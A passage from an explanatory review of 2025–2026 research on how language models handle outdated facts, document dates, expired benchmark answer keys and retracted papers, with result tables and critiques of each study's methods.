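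Another approach is to retire an old value as soon as a new one replaces it. Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, tested this on changing facts about software, such as configuration settings and version numbers. Ordinary retrieval with a small model was right 20 to 47 percent of the time, because the search could barely distinguish old values from new ones. With the replacement rule, it was right 95 to 100 percent of the time. The rule suits settings that have exactly one current value. For statistics, it could let a hasty new estimate replace a reviewed figure unless the rule also accounted for review status.

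### Results for newer models

*Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on 144 questions about fast-changing facts in areas such as sports, finance and politics.

| Model | Right without search | Right with search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48.6% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.0% | 64.6% |
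| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.0% | 51.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.4% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16.7% | 40.3% |

These scores don't represent ordinary use, because experts wrote 64 of the questions to make leading models fail. To find the causes of the errors, which are more informative, the researchers checked whether each search had found the necessary evidence. They then ran the model again with only the right pages and, if it succeeded, once more with other pages added. Of the GPT-5.4 failures they reviewed, 89 percent involved a mistake in using the evidence and 28 percent a mistake in finding it, with some involving both.

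In a second test, Hu and colleagues gave smaller models a fixed set of documents. GPT-5.4-mini answered 70.8 percent of the questions correctly when it had only the right documents. The table shows the results when the researchers added up to 20 misleading ones.

| Documents added | GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 70.8% |
| Outdated documents | 64.6% |
| Outdated documents and pages that answer a slightly different question | 55.6% |
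| The same mix, plus fabricated documents and old documents with new dates | 43.1% |
| The same documents, with web addresses hidden | 34.0% |

Outdated documents alone lowered the scores of GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3.8-27B by about 6 points each. The models in HoH lost far more from a single outdated passage, but the comparison is rough because the questions and scoring were different.

Hu and colleagues argue that HoH is too easy to test newer models well, because nearly all of its misleading passages are older than the right one, so choosing the newest passage is enough to answer correctly. That makes the older models' failures on HoH more serious, since they couldn't reliably follow even this simple rule. It also means a high score would not show that a model weighs evidence.

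The large losses came when the newest document was not the best one. A page from 2026 may be about the wrong country or award, and a website may put a new date on an old story. GPT-5.4-mini did better against the fabricated and redated documents when it first judged each document's relevance and reliability in a separate step. With web addresses visible, its accuracy rose from 43.1 to 57.6 percent. With only outdated documents, the extra step lowered accuracy slightly.

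### Outdated answers from stored knowledge

A model can also give an outdated answer when it is given no document. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) asked six small models about 1,342 facts from Wikidata, such as who leads a government, coaches a team or owns a company. When asked who governed Pennsylvania in 2024, Llama 2 named Wolf, who was still in office when the model's training data ended in September 2022. It named Bilić as the 2026 coach of the football club NK Lokomotiva, though he is not in the record of the club's coaches.

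An outdated answer and an invented one are both wrong, but the outdated answer could still be useful with a date attached, while the invented one should be discarded.

Methods that rely on signs of uncertainty often miss outdated answers, because models can give those answers confidently. One such method missed an average of 55 percent of the outdated answers that Elbadry and colleagues tested. Models gave about 31 percent of the outdated answers with more confidence than the median correct answer.

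The researchers therefore trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict whether a fact has changed since a model's training data ended. The probe reads the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally, as it begins to answer. They measured the probe's accuracy as the chance that it rates a changed fact higher than an unchanged one, so guessing would score 0.5. The probe scored between 0.83 and 0.95, depending on the model, while existing methods based on uncertainty or correctness averaged between 0.49 and 0.57. A second probe distinguished formerly true answers from invented ones, with scores from 0.89 to 0.995.

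Elbadry and colleagues ran several controls to test other explanations for the probe's scores. Questions about 2026 are more likely to involve a changed fact than questions about 2015, so the probe might score well from the year alone. The main scores therefore cover only years after each model's training data ended. Without this restriction, they were about 0.07 higher on average. No fact appeared in both the training and test questions, so the probe couldn't memorize the answers. Removing the parts of the activations that predicted uncertainty and correctness made almost no difference to the scores.

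In another control, pairs of models with different training cutoffs answered the same questions about facts that had changed between the two dates. Probe scores were almost always higher for the model with the earlier cutoff. This makes it unlikely that the probes respond only to a question's wording or the fame of its subject. But each model had its own probe, trained with labels that depended on that model's cutoff, so the difference may come partly from how the researchers trained the probes.

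Training can't give a model information about later events. Elbadry and colleagues suggest that the signal reflects how strongly several possible answers compete inside the model. The models seem to make little use of it. When the researchers removed the signal, none of the 300 Llama 2 answers they tested changed, and fewer than 10 percent changed in each of three other models.

The models had only 2 billion to 9 billion parameters, and the facts all had clear start and end dates. It is unknown whether the method works for much larger models or for gradual changes, such as a shift in scientific opinion. The method also requires access to a model's activations, which users of commercial chatbots don't have.

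### Answer keys that expire

Changing facts also cause problems for benchmarks that weren't designed to test them. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compared the answer keys of five popular benchmarks with answers found on the web in July 2025. The last column is the product of the paper's two percentages, which gives the share of all questions with an expired answer.

| Benchmark | Time-sensitive questions | Expired answers among these | Expired answers among all questions |
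|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (2017) | 2.2% | 37.1% | 0.8% |
| BoolQ (2019) | 13.8% | 63.8% | 8.8% |
| Natural Questions (2019) | 10.2% | 24.2% | 2.5% |
| TruthfulQA (2022) | 19.6% | 36.9% | 7.2% |
| SelfAware (2023) | 11.2% | 28.3% | 3.2% |

Outdated answer keys can make a model with newer knowledge look worse. The answer key for the SelfAware benchmark still lists China as the most populous country, so a model that correctly answers India loses a point. GPT-4o mini gave an up-to-date answer that contradicted the answer key on 17 to 24 percent of time-sensitive questions, depending on the benchmark.

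The percentages are uncertain. When people checked a sample of the web answers, they judged about 90 percent accurate, so some of the apparent changes may be search errors. The BoolQ figure is also hard to reconcile with the other results. GPT-4o mini matched the current facts on 78 percent of BoolQ's time-sensitive questions. If 64 percent of the keys had expired, the model would have contradicted the key at least 42 percent of the time, but Jiang and colleagues report only 17 percent.

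BoolQ supplies a passage with each question, and these passages made models more likely to give old answers. Without the passages, Qwen 2.5 7B agreed with current facts 2.7 percentage points more often than with the answer key, but with them it agreed with the key 12.2 points more often. Unlike the prompts in HoH, these prompts gave no date for the passage, so the model had little indication that it was old.

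Newer benchmarks have the same problem. Hu and colleagues found that 76 percent of the annotation errors they identified in their own questions came from answers that had changed.

A benchmark can remain useful even when its documents change. *Still Fresh?* (Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues, 2026) compared documents from October 2024 and October 2025, using 203 questions from the programming site Stack Overflow about LangChain, a set of tools for building AI applications. LangChain's main collection shrank by 67 percent in that time, but the 2025 documents still supported every key fact needed to answer 202 of the questions. Much of the relevant material in 2025 came from related projects.

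The ranking of 14 search models also stayed similar. Only one of the 91 pairs of models changed places when ranked by how many relevant documents they found, and 14 pairs did when ranked by how many of the key facts their results covered.

These results are good news for people who compare search systems, provided they judge the documents again at each date, as Kuissi and colleagues did. The results are less reassuring about the answers, because the researchers checked whether later documents supported the key facts from the original Stack Overflow answers, but not whether those answers were still the best advice. A tool that has moved to a competing project, for example, may not help someone who still uses LangChain.

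### Why the age of a stored copy is a poor guide

Companies often give AI systems a stored copy of their data, since querying the original databases every time would be slow or expensive. *ChurnBench* (Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick, 2026) tests how often such copies lead to outdated answers. It simulates a company's software licenses, users, prices and contracts, and records every change in a ledger. A wrong answer counts as a freshness error only if it was right when the system last updated the data it used. If it was also wrong then, it counts as a reasoning error.

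The researchers expected freshness errors to increase with the age of the copy. The table shows the number of errors in 180 tasks.

| Time since the system built the copy | Regular updates on | Regular updates off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 7 | 7 |
| 14 days | 4 | Not tested |
| 28 days | 4 | 45 |

With regular updates, a copy made four weeks earlier caused no more errors than one made the day before, because the system had since replaced most of its contents. The time since the last update is a better guide than the age of the copy, but it isn't enough by itself. After 28 days without updates, user records and license assignments caused 25 errors, prices caused 20, and contract terms caused none because they rarely changed.

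Singh and colleagues conclude that the risk depends on the update interval multiplied by the rate of change. Records go out of date at very different rates, so a label that gives only the date of the last update could make a four-week-old contract term look less reliable than a week-old price, even though the price is more likely to have changed.

The experiment used simulated data and one model, Nemotron 3 Ultra. The counts of 4 and 7 with regular updates are too small to rank, but the difference between 4 and 45 is clear. Better reasoning alone wouldn't have prevented these errors, because the answers were correct for the data the model received. To warn users, a system would need to give the model the time of the last update and some indication of how often that kind of record changes.

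### Separating age from content

HoH can't show how much a passage's date affects a model's answer, because its old and new passages also differ in content. They contain different answers, and editors may have changed other sentences in the same month. A model may also choose the old passage because it matches what the model learned in training, or the new one because of its wording or position.

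Hu and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of dates by swapping the dates of correct and outdated documents while leaving the text unchanged. This lowered accuracy by 7.3 percentage points. Swapping the web domains of correct and unreliable documents lowered it by 23.6 points. They conclude that models rely heavily on dates and sources, and too little on content.

The first result suggests a more limited role for dates. A model that relied only on the date labels would have answered most questions wrongly after the swap. Real web pages also contain clues to their age, such as a mention of a recent match or election. A careful reader may be right to ignore a date label that contradicts such a clue.

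## Experiments that change only a date

To use a document carefully, a reader needs to know both its date and the date the question is about. Researchers can change either date and leave the rest of the prompt the same. Such experiments suggest that models react too strongly to the document's date and too weakly to the question's date.

### Invented publication dates

*Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models as re-rankers on 129 questions from two standard collections for evaluating search engines. For each question, the model first sorted 100 passages by relevance. The researchers then put an invented publication date before each passage and had the model sort the list again. The dates rose by one year with each place in the list, from January 1, 1926 for the top passage to 2025 for the last.

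To measure the effect, they compared the dates in the top ten before and after the second sort:

year shift = average year of the new top ten − average year of the old top ten

The passages in the original top ten are always dated 1926 to 1935. Suppose the passage in 40th place, dated 1965, moves into the top ten and pushes out the tenth, dated 1935. The other nine stay, so the top ten's average date rises by (1965 − 1935) ÷ 10 = 3 years. If the model sorted purely by date, newest first, the list would reverse and the average would rise by 90 years.

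| Model | Year shift, 2021 collection | Year shift, 2022 collection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 3.91 | 4.78 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.24 | 2.97 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2.80 | 2.18 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.05 | 2.79 |
| GPT-4 | 1.32 | 1.86 |
| GPT-4o | 1.30 | 1.40 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.82 | 1.46 |

Larger models shifted less than smaller ones from the same company. Individual passages sometimes moved much further than average, by as many as 95 places with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

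Some of the shift may have nothing to do with dates. Because the oldest dates all start at the top, any reshuffling makes the top ten newer, even if the model ignores the dates. Fang and colleagues don't report a second sort without dates, which would have shown how much the order changes anyway. Random reshuffling would also make the bottom of the list older, as they found.

Their second experiment is more convincing. The researchers asked four open models to choose the more relevant of two passages that human judges had graded equally relevant. They then dated the chosen passage 1980 and the other 2025, and asked again with the passages in the same order. Llama 3 8B reversed its choice in 25 percent of pairs on average, Llama 3 70B in 21 percent, Qwen 2.5 7B in 12 percent and Qwen 2.5 72B in 9 percent.

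Giving both passages the same date would have shown how many reversals come from adding any text. Some reversals are reasonable, since the newer of two equally relevant pages is often the better choice for a question about tax rates, though not for one about the melting point of lead. But the prompt asked only about relevance, and a website can change a page's date without updating its content. Fang and colleagues point out that some sites already do this to rank higher in ordinary search engines.

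### Newness compared with reliability

Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026), in *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, compared the influence of dates with that of reliability labels. They gave seven open models, with up to 14 billion parameters, a list of 16 readings of an invented risk score and a written summary that contradicted the readings. Each model had to predict whether the next reading would be high or low.

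In one test, the two sources had timestamps and covered different periods, and the newer source was always right. In another, they covered the same period, but one was visibly faulty, with either half the readings missing or a note warning that the observations behind the summary were incomplete or corrupted. Most models lost more accuracy in the second test, so they followed timestamps more consistently than signs of poor quality.

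The two tests weren't equally hard, because a list with half its readings missing can still show a clear trend. The design also can't show whether the models would have followed a newer source that was wrong. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, sources seemed to matter more than dates, but those experiments swapped web domains, which convey prestige. A note about corrupted data describes the evidence itself, and models may find that kind of label harder to use.

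### Outdated documents that overturn right answers

Preferring new documents helps little when the only document available is outdated. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 reversals, cases in which an official source once supported one answer and now supports another. Of these, 87 are from medicine, 100 from law, 60 from software and 70 from the policies of online platforms. In one legal reversal, the US Supreme Court in 2024 ended a 40-year-old doctrine under which courts deferred to federal agencies.

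The researchers first asked each question without a document, then added a short statement of the old position. "Poisoning" is their name for the resulting errors, although the statements come from genuine sources and nobody tampered with them. The overturn rate counts only questions that the model can answer unaided:

overturn rate = right answers that the outdated document turns wrong ÷ all right answers without a document

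Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, answered 51 medical questions correctly in the comparison below. When given a neutrally worded outdated document, it got 19 of those wrong, an overturn rate of 37 percent. The researchers varied both the document's heading and the instruction that followed it.

| Heading and instruction | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral heading with the year, no instruction | 37% | 30% |
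| "Most current" heading with the year, no instruction | 61% | 34% |
| Neutral heading, instruction to follow the document | 75% | 66% |
| "Most current" heading, instruction to follow the document | 76% | 66% |

The instruction included the words "if it conflicts with prior knowledge, follow the dated documentation." A model that gave the outdated answer was following the prompt, so the lower two rows measure instruction-following as well as judgment. The first row is the fairest measure of how much an old document alone misleads a model. Falsely labeling the document as current misled Qwen considerably but made little difference to Llama, as the second row shows.

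When given a current document and told to follow it, the models corrected 97 to 100 percent of the medical answers they had got wrong unaided. This shows that they could understand and use the documents. But a model that believed everything it read would also score 100 percent, so the high scores aren't evidence of good judgment.

Overturn rates also varied by subject. The table gives the results with the "most current" heading and the instruction to follow the document.

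| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |

Larger models weren't consistently more resistant. Better knowledge didn't protect GPT-5.5 either. It answered at least 92 percent of the questions in each subject correctly without documents, but one outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 right answers in medicine (89 percent). The appendix with this result doesn't include the prompt, but the study's standard condition combines the "most current" heading with the instruction to follow the document. If GPT-5.5 received that prompt, the result shows that it defers to an outdated document when told to, but not how often it would do so without being told. In the other subjects, the document overturned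 12 of 46 right answers in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy.

Recognizing that a document is outdated didn't reliably prevent the error. In a separate test, Ahmed and colleagues showed Llama 3.1 8B each medical recommendation with its date and asked whether it was current. The model called all 87 outdated recommendations superseded, yet when told to follow those documents, it wrongly answered 35 of the 53 questions it could answer correctly unaided. Its answers about whether recommendations were current weren't very informative, though, because it also called 39 of the 87 current ones superseded.

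The documents were much shorter than real guidelines. Each gave a year and a recommendation, without the reasons, references or version history that might help a reader judge whether a guideline still applies.

### One document, two dates

In the experiments so far, the current and outdated documents give different advice, so a model might respond to the advice itself rather than to whether it is current. Ahmed and colleagues removed this difference for 50 reversals whose official sources clearly state when the old position ended. They gave each model the old document twice with the same question and two possible answers, once dating the question before the change and once after it.

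Suppose a 2015 guideline recommends a treatment and a health agency withdraws it in March 2022. A model asked as of 2020 should give the guideline's answer, and a model asked as of 2024 should give the new one. The measure is the difference between the two:

applicability gap = share of old answers while the document is valid − share of old answers after it lapses

If a model gives the old answer to 45 of 50 questions at the earlier date and to 39 at the later one, its gap is 0.90 − 0.78 = 0.12. A perfect model has a gap of 1. A model that always follows the document or always ignores it has a gap of 0.

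One version of the prompt gave the model only the dates. The other two also stated the document's validity boundary, one in a sentence and the other in a small table.

| Model | Dates only | Boundary in a sentence | Boundary in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

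With dates alone, Qwen 72B switched from the old answer to the new one in 6 of 50 cases, and Llama 70B in 7. When the prompt stated the boundary, Qwen switched in all 50 cases with both the sentence and the table format. Llama switched in 47 with the sentence and all 50 with the table. The two small models improved much less, even though they only had to compare two dates.

The low scores with dates alone don't necessarily show poor reasoning. That prompt didn't include the date the guideline lapsed, so the model had to have learned about the change in training. The researchers used all 50 reversals for every model, whether or not it had learned about them. A person who had never heard of the withdrawal couldn't have switched correctly either. They could at best have said that a nine-year-old guideline may be out of date, but the test allowed only two answers.

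The boundary results are easier to interpret. They show that the large models can compare a date with a stated limit and base their answer on the result. In documents prepared for an AI system, "valid until March 2022" is therefore far more useful than "published in 2015."

### Results for newer models

Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, ran a similar test on newer models, which judged another system's answers. Each answer cited an internet technical standard that a later one had replaced. The citation was right if the question was about a date before the replacement and wrong if it was about a date after it. The judges saw the titles, dates and summaries of both standards, but the researchers had removed any sentence in the summaries that mentioned the replacement.

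| Judge | Objected when the standard was outdated | Objected when it was still valid |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 of 48 | 3 of 48 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 31 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B (pilot study) | 42 of 48 | 43 of 48 |

The first four judges took the date of the question into account. Qwen 2.5 32B objected to nearly every old standard, whatever the date, so it made 42 correct objections but also 43 mistaken ones. Adding two worked examples to the prompt reduced the mistaken objections to 5.

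This test was easier than the dates-only test of Ahmed and colleagues, because the newer standard's date showed when the old one could have lapsed. The judges still had to infer that one standard replaced the other, and may have relied partly on the similarity between the two. They also sometimes objected to older standards that a later one had merely updated, but only when the titles were nearly identical.

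The position of the date in the prompt also matters. *ViAdminShift* (2026) is a benchmark about Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, in which some wards absorbed others. Models gave only the old arrangement less often when the question included an "as of" date than when today's date was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. The difference was 74 percentage points for GPT-6 without step-by-step reasoning, and seven of the eight models improved clearly. With reasoning, a date in the question eliminated such answers in every model tested except Muse-Glimmer.

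Newer models can also switch back to an old answer. Under an ordinary system prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 gave only the old arrangement for 6 percent of 80 absorbed wards, but this rose to at least 80 percent when the system prompt gave the date as January 1, 2025. The old arrangement is a sensible answer for that date because it falls at the start of the reform year. GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 can therefore respond to the date of asking much more strongly than the Qwen and Llama models did when given only dates, at least for a reform they know about.

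Dates can also influence answers to questions that don't depend on the date. *Dating the Model* (2026) reports that changing the current date in the system prompt affected scores on standard tests, including tests of mathematics, programming and translation. The researchers had a language model check nearly 29,000 questions for answers that change over time, and it classified none as dependent on the date.

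### Swapping a model's internal states

Ahmed and colleagues also looked inside Qwen 72B and Llama 70B to see how the date of asking influences the answer. As a model processes a prompt, it computes a long list of numbers for each token at each layer. They ran the same prompt with an early date and a late date, copied the numbers at the date's position from the early-date run into the late-date run, and measured how far the model's preference moved back toward the old answer.

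The preference was measured in logits, the raw scores a model gives to possible next tokens. Each extra logit multiplies the odds of an answer by about 2.7. The copied numbers shifted the preference by 23.1 logits in Qwen and 7.8 in Llama, as much as changing the date in the prompt did.

Two controls showed that not just any interference would do this. Copying a run's numbers back into the same run had no effect. Copying the numbers around the document's own date, which was the same in both prompts, shifted the preference by at most 0.04 logits.

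The size of the main effect is not very surprising, because the researchers made the copy at the first layer, where the numbers contain little besides the date itself. This was almost the same as retyping the date. The timing of the effect's arrival at the end of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, is more informative. About three quarters of the effect had arrived there by layer 39 of 80 in Llama, and 80 percent by layer 63 of 80 in Qwen.

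Attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in the text, performed much of the early computation. The researchers chose promising heads using 10 reversals and tested them on 10 others. In those tests, eight of Qwen's ten heads and seven of Llama's fifteen had a clear effect. The same heads helped the models compare ordinary dates and decide whether a number was above a threshold. The models therefore seem to judge validity using a general ability to compare quantities.

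These results can't explain why dates alone so often fail to change an answer, because the researchers used only cases in which the model already preferred the right answer at both dates. Each model had at most 20 such cases, all with two fixed answer options. Other components may matter when a model writes freely.

### Why dates matter both too much and too little

Fang and colleagues found that dates influence rankings even when they shouldn't. Ahmed and colleagues found that answers often stay the same when a date should change them. Both results make sense if a model treats newness as a merit, like good writing or a respected publisher, without working out whether a statement still applies.

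A re-ranker compares many passages, so a preference for newness has many chances to change their order. In the 50-reversal test, the model is given only one document. No newer document competes with it, and the document's date stays the same when the date of asking changes. A preference for newness therefore can't affect the answer, and the model follows the document at both dates. To switch correctly, it would have to work out whether the guideline had stopped applying by the date in the question.

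Qwen 2.5 32B's results in Shah and colleagues' pilot study fit this explanation especially well. The model treated old standards as faulty even when the question concerned a time when they were in force. The newer judges did much better, so the error is avoidable.

The explanation remains an inference from different experiments. Fang and colleagues changed the document's date and asked about relevance, whereas Ahmed and colleagues changed the date of the question and asked for an answer. The two experiments had only the Llama and Qwen model families in common. A direct test would use the same models and documents, change each date separately, and include facts that never expire.

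### Re-ranking by date

A developer can also try to remove outdated documents before the model sees them. Ahmed and colleagues tested a re-ranker that takes the four passages most similar to the question and scores each one:

score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 if the text contains explicit wording about a replacement

Recency runs from 0 for the oldest year in the collection to 1 for the newest. Suppose the collection covers 2004 to 2024 and contains two guidelines, neither of which mentions a replacement. The old one, from 2014, has a similarity of 0.8 and scores 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65. The current one, from 2024, has a similarity of only 0.7 but scores 0.85, so it ranks first. Swapping their dates would put the old guideline first, with a score of 0.90 against 0.60 for the current one.

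The researchers tested the re-ranker on collections with one current and two outdated documents for each question. The table shows how often the final answer failed with ordinary search and with the re-ranker.

| Subject and model | Correct dates | No dates |
|---|---|---|
| Law, Qwen 2.5 7B | 64% → 54% | 67% → 66% |
| Law, GPT-4o | 70% → 61% | 75% → 71% |
| Medicine, Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.9% → 56.3% | 59.8% → 57.5% |
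| Medicine, GPT-4o | 62.1% → 52.9% | 49.4% → 50.6% |

Correct dates reduced failures by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points, and three of the four reductions were statistically significant. More than half the answers still failed. Without dates, the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. With incorrect dates, the re-ranker never put the current document first in any subject, so it did worse than ordinary search.

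The test also favored the re-ranker because, as in HoH, every question was about something that had changed. In the example above, the ten-year difference in age outweighs any difference in similarity smaller than 0.5. A system with this rule could easily rank a recent page that only mentions a metal above a 1950 handbook that gives its correct melting point.

### Records with missing replacements

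A list of which documents replaced which would be more useful than publication dates if it were complete. Shah and colleagues tested the effect of an incomplete list. When the record correctly gave the cited standard's status, each of the four newer judges caught at least 47 of the 48 outdated citations. The researchers then deleted half the replacements from the record, so it wrongly listed 24 outdated standards as "in force." The table shows how many of those 24 each judge caught.

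| Judge | No record | Record says "in force" | Same record, with a warning that it is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with no record, even though the prompt still contained the evidence of a replacement. The judges still caught only 0 to 11 of the 24 when the record was worded truthfully, with "no replacement" on file, so false statements weren't the only cause.

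Trusting an official-looking record is reasonable when nothing suggests that it has gaps. Correct entries also prevented mistakes. Without a record, GPT-5.5 wrongly objected to 8 of 48 standards that a later document had updated but not replaced. It objected to none of them when the record listed them as in force, and to 8 again when the record came with the warning. The warning seems to have made the judges disregard the record instead of weighing it against the two documents, as a careful reader would. Shah and colleagues caution that they tested only one collection of technical standards, where a replacement often repeats much of the old text. Contracts and regulations may give fewer clues.

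### Publication time and content time

Even an accurate publication date can be misleading, because a new page may repeat old news. Zhong, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts*, describe changes to an AI search system that address this problem. The authors include engineers at the Chinese search company Baidu. Their system estimates a document's content time, which is the time of the events or conditions the document describes. It also estimates an expiration cutoff for each question that is sensitive to outdated information, and accepts a document only if

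content time − expiration cutoff > 0

In one example, a user asks on August 30, 2026 who represents Luckin Coffee in its advertising. A page from August 14, 2026 says that the company has signed the skier Eileen Gu, and another from August 2024 announces Liu Yifei as brand ambassador. A search engine that favors recent pages would rank the first page higher. The system found that the first page describes an endorsement from 2021 that is no longer current, while the 2024 announcement still holds. Any cutoff between the 2021 endorsement and the 2024 announcement selects the right page.

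The researchers tested the two changes separately. An automatic evaluator judged the final answers, and human evaluators compared them with answers from the earlier version of the system. The net preference is the share of comparisons the new version won minus the share it lost.

| Change | Rise in acceptable answers, automatic evaluator | Net human preference |
|---|---|---|
| Content time instead of publication time | 4.1 points | 3.5% |
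| Estimated cutoff instead of fixed rules for freshness | 3.0 points | 2.4% |

These gains are modest, but they come from changes to a commercial system that already had rules for freshness. If evaluators preferred the new answers in 20 percent of comparisons, the old ones in 16.5 percent and neither in the rest, the net preference would be 3.5 percent, and most users would notice no difference on most questions.

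The system doesn't yet do everything the formula requires. It can estimate the day a document's content refers to, but not the full period during which a policy or version applies. A language model sets the cutoffs, and people review uncertain cases, but the part of the system that applies the cutoffs still compares them with publication dates. Zhong and colleagues call that part an approximation. That part alone would wrongly accept the new page about Eileen Gu unless the estimate of content time corrected the mistake.

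A single content date is also a poor fit for a rule that applies for years. *TimelyRAG* (2026) describes a search method that uses a document's whole validity period, if it provides one, and gives that period priority over the date the document became available. A rule valid from 2018 to 2022 has a time distance of zero from a question about 2020, and the distance grows as the question's date moves further outside that period.

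It still uses the availability date, but only to exclude documents that appeared after the question was asked. That matters when someone reconstructs a past decision. In the earlier example of the central bank's August decision, a search set to that month would return the first growth estimate and leave out the reviewed figure.

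## Audits of how models handle retracted papers and official figures

An audit asks a finished product realistic questions and compares the answers with a public record. Retracted papers suit this method well because a retraction changes a paper's review status on a known date without changing its findings. Official statistics suit it too because a statistics office publishes the number that a chatbot should give.

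### Whether models remember retractions

In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT 4o-mini the titles and abstracts of 217 articles that had attracted a lot of attention online and had been retracted or drawn other serious criticism. They asked the model to assess the quality of each article 30 times. None of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction or a relevant error.

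*ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles*, by Khedkar, reports that ChatGPT gave high ratings to most of the retracted or problematic articles in Thelwall's test. The model mentioned a controversy in only five cases, and the weaknesses it pointed out were unrelated to the reasons for the retractions. According to Khedkar, the prompt didn't ask about retractions because Thelwall thought an ordinary user wouldn't either.

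The researchers also asked ChatGPT whether specific claims from retracted articles were true. Almost two-thirds of the time, it answered that the claim was likely to be true, partly true or consistent with research. It called a claim false only 1 percent of the time. Some of the favorable answers may be right, since a journal can retract a paper for plagiarism even if its finding is sound.

These results don't show whether the model had information about the retractions and left it out, or lacked it. A better prompt could help only if the model had the information. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, therefore asked three models about the retractions directly. Journals had retracted 173 of the original 217 articles, and Thelwall used the 161 retracted before October 2023. The models had no internet access, but their training data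 ran to mid-2024 or later, so there was a fair chance that it covered the retractions.

| Model | Retracted articles it recognized | Retracted articles it declared not retracted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B | 29 of 161 (18%) | 82% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25 of 161 (16%) | 84% |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 19 of 161 (12%) | 88% |

All three models recognized the same 14 articles, while chance would have produced less than one such match, so the right answers weren't just lucky guesses. But the details they gave were often false. For example, Gemma 3 recognized that a famous paper on superconductivity had been retracted, but blamed this partly on fabricated data. The journal's notice gave other reasons, including doubts about where the tested materials came from.

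When the models answered no, they often explained that the text in the prompt gave no sign of a retraction. This suggests that they looked for a notice in the abstract instead of recalling what they had learned. Looking for a notice mostly worked for three articles in a comparison set whose titles happened to begin with "RETRACTED:". When the models received the full text of these articles, they reported the retraction in eight of nine answers.

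The rest of the comparison set was 34,070 unretracted articles from eight journals. Given titles and abstracts, the models wrongly called an article retracted in 28 cases and correctly called it not retracted in about 48,800. Given full texts, they made this error 55 times and answered correctly about 49,000 times, but gave no usable answer in nearly half of the full-text runs.

Because retractions are rare, a model's warnings can be unreliable even when its rate of false alarms is low. Suppose journals have retracted 100 papers in a collection of 100,000. At their average rates for titles and abstracts, the models would recognize 15 of the retracted papers and raise about 57 false alarms among the rest, so only about one warning in five would be right. An answer of "not retracted" would lower the chance that a paper was retracted only from 0.1 percent to 0.085 percent. The real figures could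 be worse, because Thelwall chose well-known cases.

Thelwall also asked the models to check the full texts for clear methodological errors. Gemma 3 reported such errors in 97 to 100 percent of the articles, depending on the journal, and the other two models reported them in more than half the articles from every journal. Readers can't use a warning that appears on nearly every article, and these models couldn't identify which papers deserve retraction.

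### Judging a paper by its author

False alarms are far more common when the question suggests that some papers are bad. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a 2025 experiment in which Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 publications. Fifty were retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher who has the most retractions in the site's ranking. Another 50 were papers of his that journals had not retracted, and the remaining 32 were by other authors called J. Boldt.

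On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers. They wrongly flagged almost 18 percent of Boldt's unretracted papers and about 4.5 percent of those by the other authors.

This gap suggests that the chatbots judged papers partly by the author's reputation. Some suspicion of Boldt's remaining work is reasonable, but the researchers asked only which papers had been retracted. Even the 4.5 percent is many times higher than the rate in Thelwall's comparison set. Asking a chatbot to find the retracted papers in a list implies that there are some, which may explain part of the difference.

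Three months later, the researchers tried seven of the chatbots again. The chatbots now sometimes described a paper as "worth double-checking" or as probably retracted, instead of giving a plain yes or no. Metze considers such hedging useless in practice. That seems too harsh if the chatbots hedge mainly on retracted papers, because an author could then use the hedges to decide which references to check first. The hedges would be useless if they were equally common for Boldt's retracted and intact papers.

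### Tools that search online

A tool with web access can look up a retraction instead of remembering it, but it has to find the notice, connect it with the right paper and put the warning in its answer.

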